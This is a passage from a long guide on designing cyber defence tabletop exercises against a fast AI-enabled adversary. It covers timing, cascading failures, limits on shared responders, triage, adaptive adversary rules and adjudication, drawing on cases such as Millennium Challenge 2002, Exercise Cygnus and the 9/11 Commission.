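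The Army asked the executives which existing AI tools could give its cyber defenders a decisive advantage. The executives also had to consider the Army's mix of old and new networks, which makes it hard to use any single tool everywhere. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* also reports that the group discussed how to lure and manipulate hostile AI agents, and which defensive processes the Army could eventually fully automate.

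Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, came away with 19 points to work on, none of which was a product. He distinguished between human speed, machine speed and "organizational speed", which is useful for exercise designers because an organisation is often slower than the people in it. Breaking Defense reported that the main lesson for his command was that it had to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents. His staff began drafting a scale of acceptable risk. Pugh, the Army secretary's adviser, asked whether how much humans are involved should depend on the situation, since commanders might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime. The Army also planned to pilot some tools in two cyber defence units for 30 to 90 days.

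A half-day discussion was a good way to raise these questions, but it could not test the answers. The scenario assumed that the adversary was faster than human defenders, so the exercise could not show how much faster, or at which tasks. Because the executives did not have to issue orders against a clock, their discussion could not measure how long the Army takes to approve an action, or how often an automated defence would disconnect a healthy network. Several of the companies sell automated defences and have a commercial interest in concluding that the Army needs more of them.

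A good second exercise would test the scale of acceptable risk. Officers could bring a draft and apply it to the same alarm in peacetime, during a crisis and in open conflict. The control team would then carry out exactly what the draft allowed. If the officers kept asking for exceptions, they would know the draft was not ready.

### Whether a tabletop exercise can convey machine speed

Many people in cyber defence doubt that a conversation can prepare anyone for an adversary that acts in seconds. *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), a policy paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a related criticism. It argues that AI could compress the timelines of war from seconds to milliseconds, and that the current US wargaming system cannot produce the simulations such crises require. Much of its case, however, is about institutions. It says the armed services keep poor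 records of their games, do not measure whether the games work, and struggle to involve senior leaders. The group still considers wargaming the best preparation available and wants Congress to fund a central office for it.

The sceptics are right that a tabletop exercise can't reproduce the experience of machine speed. Even with a continuous clock, the adversary moves only every two minutes. But people don't take part in events that last milliseconds. They influence them beforehand, through the permissions they grant and the limits they set, and players can examine those decisions at any pace.

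The best historical example in the group's paper supports this view. Between the world wars, American naval officers gamed aircraft carrier operations in basement rooms and discovered that carriers could operate independently of the battle line. They didn't need to experience the speed of an aircraft to learn how to use the new weapon.

Players in a more recent game also identified a decision for leaders to make in advance. Breaking Defense (2024) described a tabletop wargame about drones and unmanned vessels, run by the Washington think tank CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for such craft even if China refused to do the same, or agreed and then broke the rules. They thought this was the best way to reduce the risk of accidents and of escalation driven by algorithms.

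A tabletop exercise with a fast adversary should therefore focus on what people decide beforehand. This answers most of the sceptics' objection, but the quality of those decisions depends on facts that players can't learn from discussion. In the regional example, whether the two-alarm rule is better than a meeting depends on whether there are five or 12 false alarms in ten years, and players without data can only guess which.

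Organisers can easily collect much of the data in the weeks before the exercise. They can count how often a proposed rule would have taken effect, using last year's alarm records. They can telephone the decision-makers one night without warning to see how long it takes to reach them all, and they can time a technician disconnecting a spare machine. It is harder to find out whether the monitoring software would detect this particular adversary, which requires a technical test.

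Repeating a game also helps, because a single run can't show whether a rule is good or only worked by luck. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls wargames an ideal place to test how decisions are made in a crisis, and favours games that organisers can play many times. Replaying the same half hour with one rule changed gives a fairer comparison, and takes only minutes with a spreadsheet.

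### A timetable for the regional exercise

The regional exercise can run its clock in several ways during one day. It keeps the six one-hour turns, but they no longer represent four hours each.

| Turn | Scenario time | How the clock runs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The evening before | Stopped | Write standing rules after a general warning |
| 2 | 30 minutes | Control team applies the rules, one cycle at a time | Respond to alarms that turn out to be false |
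| 3 | First 30 minutes of the attack | The same, with 15 adversary moves | Give orders and see which ones arrive too late |
| 4 | The same 30 minutes | Slow replay with stops | Find the missed chances and rewrite the rules |
| 5 | 30 minutes of a second attack by another route | Continuous, in real time, then a discussion | Make the decisions that the rules leave to people |
| 6 | The next morning | Jump ahead | Decide what to restore first |

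The control team shouldn't tell the players which of turns 2 and 3 contains the real attack, and could swap the two turns. Turn 5 tests the exercise's main objective, the 30-minute decision on disconnection. By then the players have had a chance to correct their rules, so the organisers can compare the losses in turns 3 and 5. A smaller loss in turn 5 may partly reflect practice, because the players have already seen one attack that day.

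## Representing attacks on many targets at once

Thirty minutes into the regional attack, the adversary holds 15 systems. The region could cope with 15 incidents spread over a year, because the same specialists could repair each one and neighbours could lend staff. When all 15 happen within half an hour, the specialists cannot repair them all at once and the neighbours have no staff to spare. If the facilitator lets players work through the incidents in order, the exercise will not represent this shortage.

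Specialists run out first. Suppose the region has three incident response teams, which remove intruders from systems and restore them. The third failure, at minute 6, occupies the last free team. After that, sending a team to one organisation means refusing another.

Failures also spread to organisations that nobody attacked. A shop could run short of stock, for example, even if no intruder had touched its computers. Food and agriculture was the main sector hit in Cyber Storm IX, a US national exercise, according to the *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* (2026) describes how the disruption spread through production, distribution and retail. Food reached the shops late, grocers could not process payments, and news reports of delays confused the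 public.

Help from neighbours is also less likely to come. Electricity companies lend one another repair crews after storms. ASIS International (2024), an association of security professionals, reports that the idea of extending these agreements to cyberattacks came from an earlier GridEx, the biennial exercise for the North American power grid. But mutual aid depends on some companies being unharmed. A storm hits a limited area, while an AI adversary can attack neighbouring companies at the same time. Even a company that has found no intruder may keep its specialists at home in case it finds one later.

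Finally, nobody sees the whole attack. If the 15 failures fall roughly in proportion to the number of systems at each table, the government has lost three, the power company three, the water company two and the hospitals seven, or about one per hospital. To each duty manager this looks like an ordinary bad morning, even though the region has lost more than a third of its listed systems.

### Mapping the dependencies

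To represent failures that spread, the designer needs to know who depends on whom. A short form sent to each organisation is enough to begin with. It asks what the organisation needs from others to keep running, who supplies it, and how long the organisation can last without it. The last answer tells the control team when a failure at one table should reach another. For the regional exercise, the combined answers might include these invented entries:

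| If this fails | This suffers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at the pumping stations | Water supply across the region | Six hours, when the generators run out of fuel |
| Water supply | Cooling and sterilising at the hospitals | Four hours, when the tanks are empty |
| Remote access to substations | Every repair to the power supply, because crews have to drive out | Immediately |
| Emergency call routing | Ambulance arrivals at all six hospitals | Immediately |

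The first two rows form a chain. If engineers disconnect a substation at 3 a.m. to protect it, and nobody reconnects it, the hospitals run out of water at 1 p.m. Players are unlikely to work this out during a one-hour turn, so the control team has to calculate it beforehand.

Loops of dependencies are worse than chains. For example, engineers need working communications to restart a power grid, and communications equipment needs power. Participants in the 2021 exercise GridEx VI faced a combined cyber and physical attack and found that communications were "severely strained". HSToday reported that they judged this could "essentially halt the grid restoration process". A designer who finds a loop on the map should check whether anything breaks it, such as satellite phones, and whether the people who need the phones know where they are.

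An engineer from each organisation should check the map before play. Players learn from discovering a real dependency, but if the map shows a false one, they will spend the turn arguing about it.

### Counting shared resources once

The designer next compares the organisations' emergency plans to find any helper that more than one plan relies on. For example, all nine organisations may have contracts with the same security firm, and each plan may assume that all three of the firm's teams will be available. The plans would then require 27 teams in total, but the firm has only three.

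The control team can enforce the true limit of three repair teams by issuing three cards. A table needs a card to use a team, and the card stays on the chosen system until the repair is finished. Players can ask for outside help, which arrives as another card after a realistic delay. The same method works for generator fuel, spare equipment and the hours of the one lawyer who can approve a public warning. The adversary also needs a cap, such as the 40 parallel targets in the specification or the limited tokens CSIS gave its simulated China.

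For some resources the cap is zero. In one scenario of GridEx VIII, in November 2025, several drones targeted a switchyard at a nuclear power station and a transformer station. Utility Dive reported that American utilities can monitor drones near their sites but avoid interfering with them in flight because of federal airspace rules. A plan to stop the drones would therefore have assumed a resource that no utility had. After the exercise, the body that runs it asked governments to clarify what technology utilities may use and what help they can expect.

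### The backlog

Suppose that each of the three teams needs 45 minutes to restore a system. Together they restore four systems an hour, while the adversary takes over 30 systems an hour. The attack lasts 80 minutes, but the teams need about ten hours to restore all 40 systems, even if the adversary never takes one back. To keep pace with the attack, the region would need 23 teams.

The earlier comparison of standing rules assumed that a captured system was out of service for three days, long enough for a full rebuild. The 45 minutes here cover only restoring basic service.

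Players usually ask for more responders. The designer can compare that with the less obvious option of giving the adversary fewer systems to attack. The table assumes that teams start work as soon as a system falls, repair systems in the order they fell, and never lose a repaired system again.

| | Three teams, 40 exposed systems | Six teams, 40 exposed systems | Three teams, 20 exposed systems |
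|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the adversary to take every exposed system | 80 minutes | 80 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Systems restored per hour | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Approximate time to restore them all | 10 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Total hours of service lost | 191 | 93 | 52 |

Either doubling the number of teams or halving the number of exposed systems cuts recovery time to about five hours. But halving the exposed systems results in far less total downtime, because 20 systems never go down, while extra teams can only shorten outages that have already started.

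If the region protects those 20 systems by unplugging them for two hours each when the alarm sounds, that adds 40 hours out of use, for a total of 92, and the advantage over doubling the teams disappears. Reducing exposure is worthwhile mainly when the region can do it permanently, for example by fully hardening a system or removing a remote connection that nobody needs.

All these figures also depend on the adversary leaving restored systems alone. If it can retake one in a single two-minute cycle, the teams restore a system every 15 minutes on average and lose it two minutes later. Players who send all three teams to repair systems while the intruder is still active should see this happen. They will learn to close the intruder's route, or keep the system off the network, before restoring anything.

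### Separate cells and parallel injects

A screen showing all 40 systems would give the players an overview that nobody has in a real attack. The designer should split the players into cells, groups that see only their own part of the crisis. In the regional exercise, the four tables can move to separate rooms, each with its own section of the board. Only the control team sees the full board. Players have to telephone to find out what is happening elsewhere, and they can't use the government's email if the adversary has taken it.

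The injects then have to reach the cells at the same time. If each system takes a minute to announce, putting a facilitator in each room cuts the announcements from 40 minutes to 18, the time needed for the hospitals' systems. That is still longer than the 12 minutes available. With two facilitators for the hospitals, each covering three, the longest briefing takes nine minutes.

ENISA's June exercise on Europe's railways and ports used simultaneous attacks on a much larger scale. *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026) describes a scenario in which attackers compromised port logistics and navigation systems, halting cargo and nearly causing collisions. Interference with the railways stopped cross-border trains. Ransomware also hit transport authorities and ticketing services, and exposed sensitive information fed disinformation on social media. Participants had to share information between technical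 staff, operational managers and political leaders to understand what was happening.

Players also had to call on a shared resource, the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which is a pool of private incident response firms managed by ENISA. The reserve had never before featured in a Cyber Europe exercise. Following the procedure for requesting help is a useful test, but a harder one would have more countries ask than the reserve can serve, so that somebody had to choose between helping a port in one country and a railway in another.

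Early assessments of such exercises tend to be favourable. The Swiss NCSC's *"Cyber Europe 2026" exercise* (2026), published the day after the exercise ended, concluded that Switzerland's existing processes for cross-border incidents were effective. The NCSC had led Switzerland's participation and had not yet analysed the results in depth.

JATEC, a joint NATO and Ukrainian centre for analysis and training, hosted a NATO exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland. According to FDD's *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), Ukrainian specialists spent three days attacking a fictional country called Perantsa on behalf of its adversary, Karti. They simultaneously caused power cuts, flooding and a banking system failure. They also used AI-generated social media campaigns to tell citizens that their government could not help them.

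The NATO teams won narrowly, defending the infrastructure in two of three scenarios. Lieutenant Colonel Yvonne Rotter, who directs the German armed forces' Centre for Digitalization, said that the Ukrainians were more creative, better with AI and faster. She also said that government ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". Some participants joined from their home countries, and the teams had trouble coordinating across time zones, a problem that would not appear in an exercise held in one building.

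FDD, a Washington think tank, used the exercise to argue that NATO should hold more such exercises, and its account relies heavily on one officer's impressions. In that account, AI wrote propaganda and people played the attackers, so the exercise is better evidence about coordination during simultaneous failures than about an AI that causes them.

FDD's brief also includes a precedent for players who doubt that one attack can disable so much. In December 2024, a Russian attack on Ukraine's state registers took about 60 government databases offline for several days, including records of births, deaths and property.

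### Making triage the decision under test

With three teams and 40 failures, the most important decision is the order of repair. If the teams follow the order of the tables, the hospitals wait five and a half hours while they restore the other three organisations' 22 systems. If the teams start with the hospitals, they restore all 18 hospital systems in four and a half hours, but the pumps may stop in the meantime.

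The organisers should make the players commit to an order. In turn 6 they can ask for a written list of the first 12 systems, which is three hours' work, and the name of the person with authority to impose it on all nine organisations. Each table can write its own list before the four tables agree on a common one. The differences between the tables' lists show how far each organisation expected to come first.

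The turn 3 cards give players smaller versions of the same choice. A repair takes 45 minutes and the turn covers 30, so a team sent out during it is still busy when the turn ends. Players who send the last team to repair the outage map lose its work if they call it back when emergency call routing fails ten minutes later.

National governments must first decide whether many separate attacks add up to a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that RAND Europe, AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members over two turns. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, to carry out cyberattacks on a large scale. The government had publicly backed and funded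 the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting its own mistake.

The officials in all three countries struggled to say when the pace and scale of the attacks amounted to a national crisis rather than a routine operational problem. Each attack looked like a crime that police and company engineers deal with every week, and no single event marked the point when their usual response was no longer enough. Without agreed triggers, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

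The officials also struggled to decide which systems needed help first, because national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed government systems and critical infrastructure were to AI-enabled attacks. A dependency map drawn up before the crisis would supply part of that assessment. For public communication, participants preferred providing specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk over issuing broad warnings or staying silent.

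In the second turn, the organisers introduced a competing model that was just as capable, had few safeguards and was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. The government could perhaps reduce all the attacks at once by putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but it had no such leverage over a model already on thousands of computers. Exercise designers should decide whether simultaneous attacks have a common source that somebody can shut off, because players will look for one.

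These findings come from roughly 50 officials discussing one fictional scenario, and they record what the officials found difficult, not how well they performed. The officials also concluded that governments need independent technical capacity to evaluate AI, which AISI, one of the organisers, provides. The finding that the threshold was difficult is more persuasive because it came up in all three countries and doesn't serve any particular organiser's interest.

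Players in the regional exercise can test a threshold by writing it in turn 1. For example, they might declare a regional emergency when the backlog exceeds four hours' work for the available teams, which is 16 systems. The adversary passes that number at minute 34, before any team has finished its first repair. A threshold of intrusions at three of the nine organisations could take effect at minute 6, but only if somebody is collecting reports from all nine, and it would produce more false alarms. The control team can apply both thresholds to the same attack and show the players that the adversary compromises 14 more systems in the 28 minutes between them.

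### Overload and the control team

If an adversary takes systems more than seven times as fast as the players can restore them, and all 40 fall whatever the players do, the players may learn only that defence is hopeless. To prevent this, the designer should make sure that at least some decisions change the result, and then show the players by how much. The control team can calculate beforehand how many systems would fall if the players did nothing, and afterwards compare the players' losses with that figure. Players who lose 12 systems may feel they have failed until they learn that they would have lost all 40 by doing nothing.

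Increasing the number of targets in steps also helps, because a group that has handled six failures in one turn can see what changes when it faces 15 in the next. If the organisers want to show a situation that nobody could have saved, they should tell the players so in the debrief and discuss what the region could have done a year earlier.

The control team can become overloaded too. In turn 5, the clock runs in real time for 30 minutes and the adversary takes 15 systems. If each failure produces an alarm, a user complaint and a call from a journalist, the team has 45 injects to send. At two minutes to send each one and deal with the reply, the work takes 90 minutes, enough to occupy three controllers for the whole turn. With only one controller, the last injects would arrive an hour late, and the adversary would seem slower than intended.

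Most failures don't need their own message. A light on the cell's board can show that a system is down, which leaves the controllers free to send the few injects that require a decision. Software can release routine messages on a timer.

Large exercises spread the work among many organisations. ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2024* (2024) reports that the exercise used about 28,000 injects for roughly 5,000 participants, or between five and six each. In GridEx, a central team prepares the material and local planners use it to run their own exercises. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, asked each participating organisation to develop just one to three injects for GridEx VIII (PJM, 2025). Graham's *GridEx VIII* (2025) describes a smaller package for utilities with few staff, which choose the ready-made injects that suit their systems.

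PJM also allowed time to check that the messages would arrive. *2025 NERC GridEx VIII November DTS Meeting* (Figuli, 2025) lists a telephone test on 3 November and a test of the notification system a week later, before play on 18 and 19 November. The schedule froze the injects on 30 September, seven weeks before play. An early freeze makes it much easier to deliver many injects in parallel, but it also fixes the adversary's moves before the players have made any.

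## Letting the adversary adapt to what the players do

An adversary adapts if its next move depends on the defence it has met. Organisers can check this by asking what the adversary would have done if the players had made the opposite decision. If it would have done the same thing, it isn't adapting, however fast or cunning it looks. If organisers finalise the injects seven weeks before play, the exercise will usually fail this check.

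### Changing the target, the method or the goal

An adversary that meets a defence can turn to an easier target, try another way into the same one, or settle for a different aim. In the regional exercise, suppose the adversary can reach 24 of the 40 systems through remote access. The players close remote access at minute 20, when the adversary holds ten systems, six of them taken by that route. Of the 30 systems left, 18 are now behind a closed route and 12 are still open. Half of the 18 also have a second way in, such as a stolen staff password. If the players do nothing else, the result depends on how the adversary reacts:

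| Reaction to the closed route | Systems held at the end | Last capture |
|---|---|---|
| Works through a fixed list and fails at each closed route | 22 | As late as minute 80 |
| Changes target after one failure | 22 | Minute 46 |
| Changes target, then goes back with another method | 31 | Minute 64 |

An adversary that changes target gains no extra systems, but the players can lose 34 minutes they might have used to protect the other 12. If it changes method instead, it gains nine systems that the players thought were safe. Players who never face a change of method may conclude that closing one route protects everything behind it.

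A change of goal is easy to confuse with a change of method. If the criminal group loses its hold on the hospitals and threatens to publish patient records instead, it has changed its method but still wants to be paid. If it gave up on payment and began wiping systems to cover its tracks, it would have a new goal, and the region would have nothing left to negotiate about. The specification should state what would trigger a new goal or keep the goal fixed for the day, as the regional exercise's specification does.

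### The size of a branching script

A branching script contains a different next inject for each decision the players might make. With three options in each of six turns, the script has 729 endings. The writers also need injects for every position the players could be in at the start of a turn. There is one such position in the first turn, then 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243 in the later turns, for a total of 364. At five injects per position and 15 minutes per inject, the writers would spend 455 hours writing 1,820 injects, of which the players would see 30.

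Writers of computer games also waste effort on branches that players never see. Fendt, Harrison and colleagues, in *Achieving the Illusion of Agency*, questioned whether typical players can appreciate a branching story when they see so little of it, and built a non-branching game that only simulates choices. Simulated choices may be good entertainment, but in an exercise they would teach players that a decision had worked when it had changed nothing.

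Two turns produce only nine endings and four points, or 20 injects, so a branching script is reasonable for a short exercise built around one or two decisions.

Merging branches makes longer scripts manageable. After each turn, the control team sorts the result into one of three conditions, such as "contained", "spreading" and "mostly lost", and continues from there. Six turns then need 16 points, one at the start and three in each later turn. However, merging discards how the players reached a condition. If two groups have each lost 12 systems but only one has closed remote access, an inject about an intrusion through remote access makes sense only for the other. The control team can fix this by marking the inject to go out only if remote access is open.

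Even the full 364 points cover only the options the writers foresaw. The Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. Players who choose an option the writers didn't foresee will notice if the next inject ignores their choice.

### Rules that choose the next move

Instead of writing out every course of play, the designer can give the adversary a menu of moves and rules for choosing among them. Four rules would be enough for the regional exercise:

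1. If a system has an open route, take it.
2. If an attempt fails, treat that route as closed and try another system.
3. If no open routes remain, go back to the blocked systems and look for second routes.
4. On holding 25 systems, or running out of routes, send the ransom demand.

The rules depend on the current state of the board, so they work after any combination of player decisions. They also suit the control team's spreadsheet and its replays, because the same orders always produce the same result.

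The weakness of such rules is that players can learn them. Strand, Gorton and colleagues (2023) describe this problem in fighter pilot simulators in *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)*. Experts spend a long time writing rules for the computer-controlled aircraft, but the aircraft often behave so predictably and adapt so little that instructors have to monitor and control them by hand.

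In the regional exercise, players might notice that the adversary always attacks an open system, and so leave a worthless one exposed as bait. This is a fair tactic if a real AI agent would take the bait. If it works only because of a rule in the spreadsheet, the control team should change the rule. Choosing at random between equally good moves also hides the pattern, and recording the random numbers keeps the run repeatable.

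Some organisers have the control team invent the adversary's moves during play. The Naval War College calls this a 1½-sided game, which is meant to make players face particular decisions related to the objectives. The adversary responds to the players, but in ways that serve the organisers' agenda. Players can often tell, because problems arise just as they run out of things to discuss.

### What a free red team found in 2002

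Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise with 13,500 participants, shows what a red team can find in free play when it is trying to win. The exercise, described in *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), was set in 2007 and pitted American forces against an unnamed enemy led by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general. When the American side sent an ultimatum, Van Riper judged that his country's leaders could not accept it and that an attack would follow, so he struck first. His forces sank 19 ships in five or ten minutes by firing missiles from the ground, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, and by ramming the fleet with speedboats full of explosives.

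The clearest evidence of what a script would have missed is how Van Riper's side communicated, not its surprise attack, which a scriptwriter might have thought of. The members of the control team who scripted intelligence reports believed that once American strikes had destroyed certain communications sites, the enemy would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which the Americans could intercept. According to Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), his side instead sent its most sensitive messages by courier, and control towers used flashing lights in place of radio. The Americans' own database described this approach, but the controllers had expected the enemy to behave as they would have themselves, and they gave up their assumption about the phones only after detailed briefings.

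Van Riper had criticized the ideas the exercise was testing, and this is his own account. But the American commander he defeated also called the attack a disaster from which everyone learned.

The exercise also shows why organisers are reluctant to allow free play. Real troops were waiting to rehearse a landing within a 36-hour window, so the organisers restored the sunken ships and later scripted the outcome. A designer who wants free play should not let it disrupt any event that has to happen on schedule. In the regional exercise, for example, no afternoon turn should depend on the power company surviving the morning.

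A human red team may also plan less well than the advanced AI it is playing. The AI researcher Steven Adler played the AI in an exercise based on *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. He writes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. Organisers can partly make up for this by giving the red team days to prepare, more people, or a better map of the networks than the players have. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, an essay about a large AI role-playing game, suggests having an online audience play the AI together. Organisers can also have an AI model play the part, which has its own advantages and risks.

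The red team must not learn anything that its adversary couldn't know. In Millennium Challenge, filters on the red team's workstations hid the true positions of American forces. In Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, all teams commit to their actions before they learn what the others have chosen, as *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) explains. When the adversary makes 15 moves in a turn, the red team can't choose each one in advance, but it can write conditional orders, such as "if remote access closes, use the stolen passwords".

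| | Branching script | Rules and a menu | Free play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 364 sets of injects for six turns, or 16 with merged branches | A page of rules, a spreadsheet and some test runs | Little writing, but a skilled red team that has studied the networks |
| Repeatability | Exact, if the players choose the same options | Exact, if the control team keeps the random numbers | Poor, because people learn and change their minds |
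| Signs that it is fake | Injects ignore what the players did | The adversary repeats a pattern that players can exploit | The red team reacts to things it could not have seen |

### Judging an adversary more capable than the judges

Adjudication is harder when the adversary is more capable than the adjudicators. They may wrongly reject a plan because they can't see how it would succeed, or accept any plan because they believe the AI is brilliant.

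Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that common adjudication methods become unreliable on new problems with little experience or data to draw on, partly because organisers treat adjudicators as impartial when they are in fact the dominant players. Speakers at a Naval War College forum reported that physical combat is relatively easy to adjudicate, but that the effects of surveillance, information campaigns and cyber operations are much harder (summarised in Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022, *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches*).

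It helps to separate what the adversary tries from whether it succeeds. The adjudicators then only have to check whether the route an attack needs is open, which they can do without being clever enough to invent the attack themselves.

**Fixed rules** represent the adversary's superiority with numbers chosen beforehand, such as the optional one-in-five failure rate in the regional exercise. They are quick to apply and treat everyone alike, but they don't cover moves that their writers didn't foresee.

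**Expert judgement** can deal with unforeseen moves. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* describes matrix games, in which one side argues that its action will work, the other gives reasons why it won't, and a referee sets the odds before rolling dice. But expert judgement is inconsistent. Even experienced facilitators of Intelligence Rising differed in how they resolved questions such as whether an advanced AI system was safe.

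**Computed outcomes** come from a simulation or spreadsheet, which can apply the rules to 40 systems at once but can also hide mistakes. In Millennium Challenge, nobody noticed that the simulation had prevented some American defences from shooting down air-launched missiles until the surprising result of the missile attack led people to look. When an expert removed all hits by those missiles, the fleet's losses fell by one ship.

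*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) compared two methods of adjudication, using AI models as judges. The judges ruled on 378 player actions from nine games, with every dice roll kept the same so that only the rulings could change the outcomes. Running the same judge a second time changed 14 to 16% of outcomes when judges set the difficulty of each action freely, but only 3 to 6% when they started from a rulebook figure and could adjust it. If human adjudicators varied as much, repeating the 15 rulings in a half-hour turn would change about two outcomes under free judgement and fewer than one under adjusted rules.

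The total number of successes can hide such changes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successful actions rose by only eight because most of the reversals cancelled out. Checking whether the adversary wins "about the right amount" would miss most of the disagreement. Epstein measured consistency, not correctness, and used a single exercise scenario, so the percentages may differ in others, but the results support starting from a written figure and requiring a reason for any departure from it.

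### Tying each success to the specification

The greatest danger with an AI adversary is that it succeeds whenever the plot needs it to. "It's an AI, it found a way" is hard for players to dispute. To prevent this, the control team should require every success to follow from a line in the adversary specification, and record which line. The regional specification would settle most cases:

| Proposed success | What the specification says | Ruling |
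|---|---|---|
| The AI takes the outage map two minutes after its last capture | One further system per cycle unless blocked | Stands |
| It reaches patient records after staff unplug the server | Cannot reach a disconnected system | Fails |
| It finds a new software flaw after the players block the two it brought | Finds no more that day | Fails |
| It imitates a manager's voice and persuades a technician to plug the server back in | Nothing | Needs a new rule |

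If turn 6 includes a ransom note about those patient records, the control team has to rewrite the note. The imitated voice is harder to handle, because the move is plausible and the specification doesn't mention it. The control team could add a rule that such a call works half the time, but never if the technician rings back on a known number. It should then apply the rule for the rest of the day and tell the players about it in the debrief.

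The test also applies to the players' successes. In an earlier American exercise, Unified Vision 2001, the control team told Van Riper that the United States had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the American commander had never known where they were. Zenko explains that the organisers assumed future sensors would find them. With a written specification for the American side, somebody would have had to say which sensor found the missiles, and when.

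Recording reasons also helps players accept bad news. *Wargaming Strategic Linkage* (Perla and Markowitz, 2009) lists producing outcomes that players can understand and take ownership of among the main challenges of game design. For example, an engineer who learns that the AI got in through a password her company never cancelled knows what to fix after the exercise.

The regional exercise can combine these methods. In turns 2 to 4, the adversary follows the menu of rules, because the replay needs it to behave the same way each time. In turn 5, two or three people play the adversary freely within the specification, choosing one move every two minutes. Turn 6, set the morning after, needs only three prepared versions of the damage.

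Free play in turn 5 spoils the planned comparison with turn 3, because a change in losses might come from a cleverer adversary or from better standing rules. The control team can recover the comparison by running the turn 3 menu against the players' turn 5 orders. If the adversary takes six systems using the menu and 11 when played by the human red team, the extra five reflect gaps in the standing rules that the red team found.

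## Why exercises drift toward familiar threats and how to check for it

An adversary can adapt well and still be familiar to the players. In the regional exercise, the AI is fast and resourceful, but it works for a criminal group that wants a ransom, and most organisations already have a plan for that. Scenarios tend to drift toward known threats at several points in planning, usually for sensible reasons.

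### How familiar threats get in

Busy planners save work by starting from last year's scenario, a recent incident or a library of ready-made injects, and AI tools that write injects can repeat known incidents too. Copying can spread one early choice widely. The British government's risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 all based their scenario for a new infectious disease on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, according to Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Scotland's assessment replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones, Wales relied on the UK document and Northern Ireland followed the same approach, so all four governments shared the same assumption.

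Sponsors also ask for a plausible scenario, so that players take it seriously. The British assessments included a scenario only if it was "challenging yet plausible" and met a threshold of likelihood. People often judge likelihood by counting past cases, so a threat with no past cases is less likely to qualify, however much harm it could do.

Experts can make the same mistake, because they know past events best. In August 1999, analysts at the US Federal Aviation Administration considered whether Osama bin Laden's followers might carry out a suicide hijacking. They judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004). This was a reasonable inference from earlier hijackings, but those were the wrong cases to compare with the threat. Suicide bombers had already used trucks,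 and the Commission did not think it far-fetched that they might use planes next.

Finally, a scenario has to suit existing plans and agencies, and every organisation that sends people wants them to have something to do. In the regional exercise, a ransom demand gives the lawyers a payment to rule on and the press officers a statement to write. If nobody controlled the AI, the players might not know whose job it was to deal with it. That uncertainty is a good reason to run such a scenario, but a writer who wants the day to go smoothly will put someone in control of the AI.

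### What Britain rehearsed before Covid-19

Hallett concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The 2019 risk assessment put the worst case at 820,000 deaths for pandemic influenza and 200 for any other new infectious disease. Officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, which implies an average of 24,600 deaths a year. Even if a new disease had killed 200 people every year, it would have added less than 1% to that average, so the assumed size of such an outbreak made it a low priority however likely it was.

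The main exercises had the same gap. In February 2016, Exercise Alice rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants debated whether isolation should be voluntary or enforced, and asked about South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its outbreak the year before.

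That October, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, the pandemic affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 deaths. Play began in the seventh week of the pandemic, so the participants couldn't practise stopping the virus early.

Britain had rehearsed a small coronavirus outbreak and a huge influenza pandemic, but never a new disease on a national scale. Before 2020, no exercise covered mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or lockdowns. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or its public health agency had looked at Alice and Cygnus together and asked how the country might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. Combining them would have taken little imagination. In 2018 the World Health Organization had added "Disease X" to its list of research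 priorities, acknowledging that an unknown infection might cause the next pandemic.

A less familiar scenario might still not have been enough, because poor follow-up would have wasted its findings too. An exercise in 2003 had already drawn attention to contact tracing, quarantine and protective equipment. The health department never assigned Alice's 12 recommended actions to anyone, and 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete in June 2020.

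### What the United States rehearsed before 9/11

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, some people had imagined hijackers using aircraft as weapons, and some exercises had included that scenario. The 9/11 Commission still counted a lack of imagination among the government's failures before the attacks.

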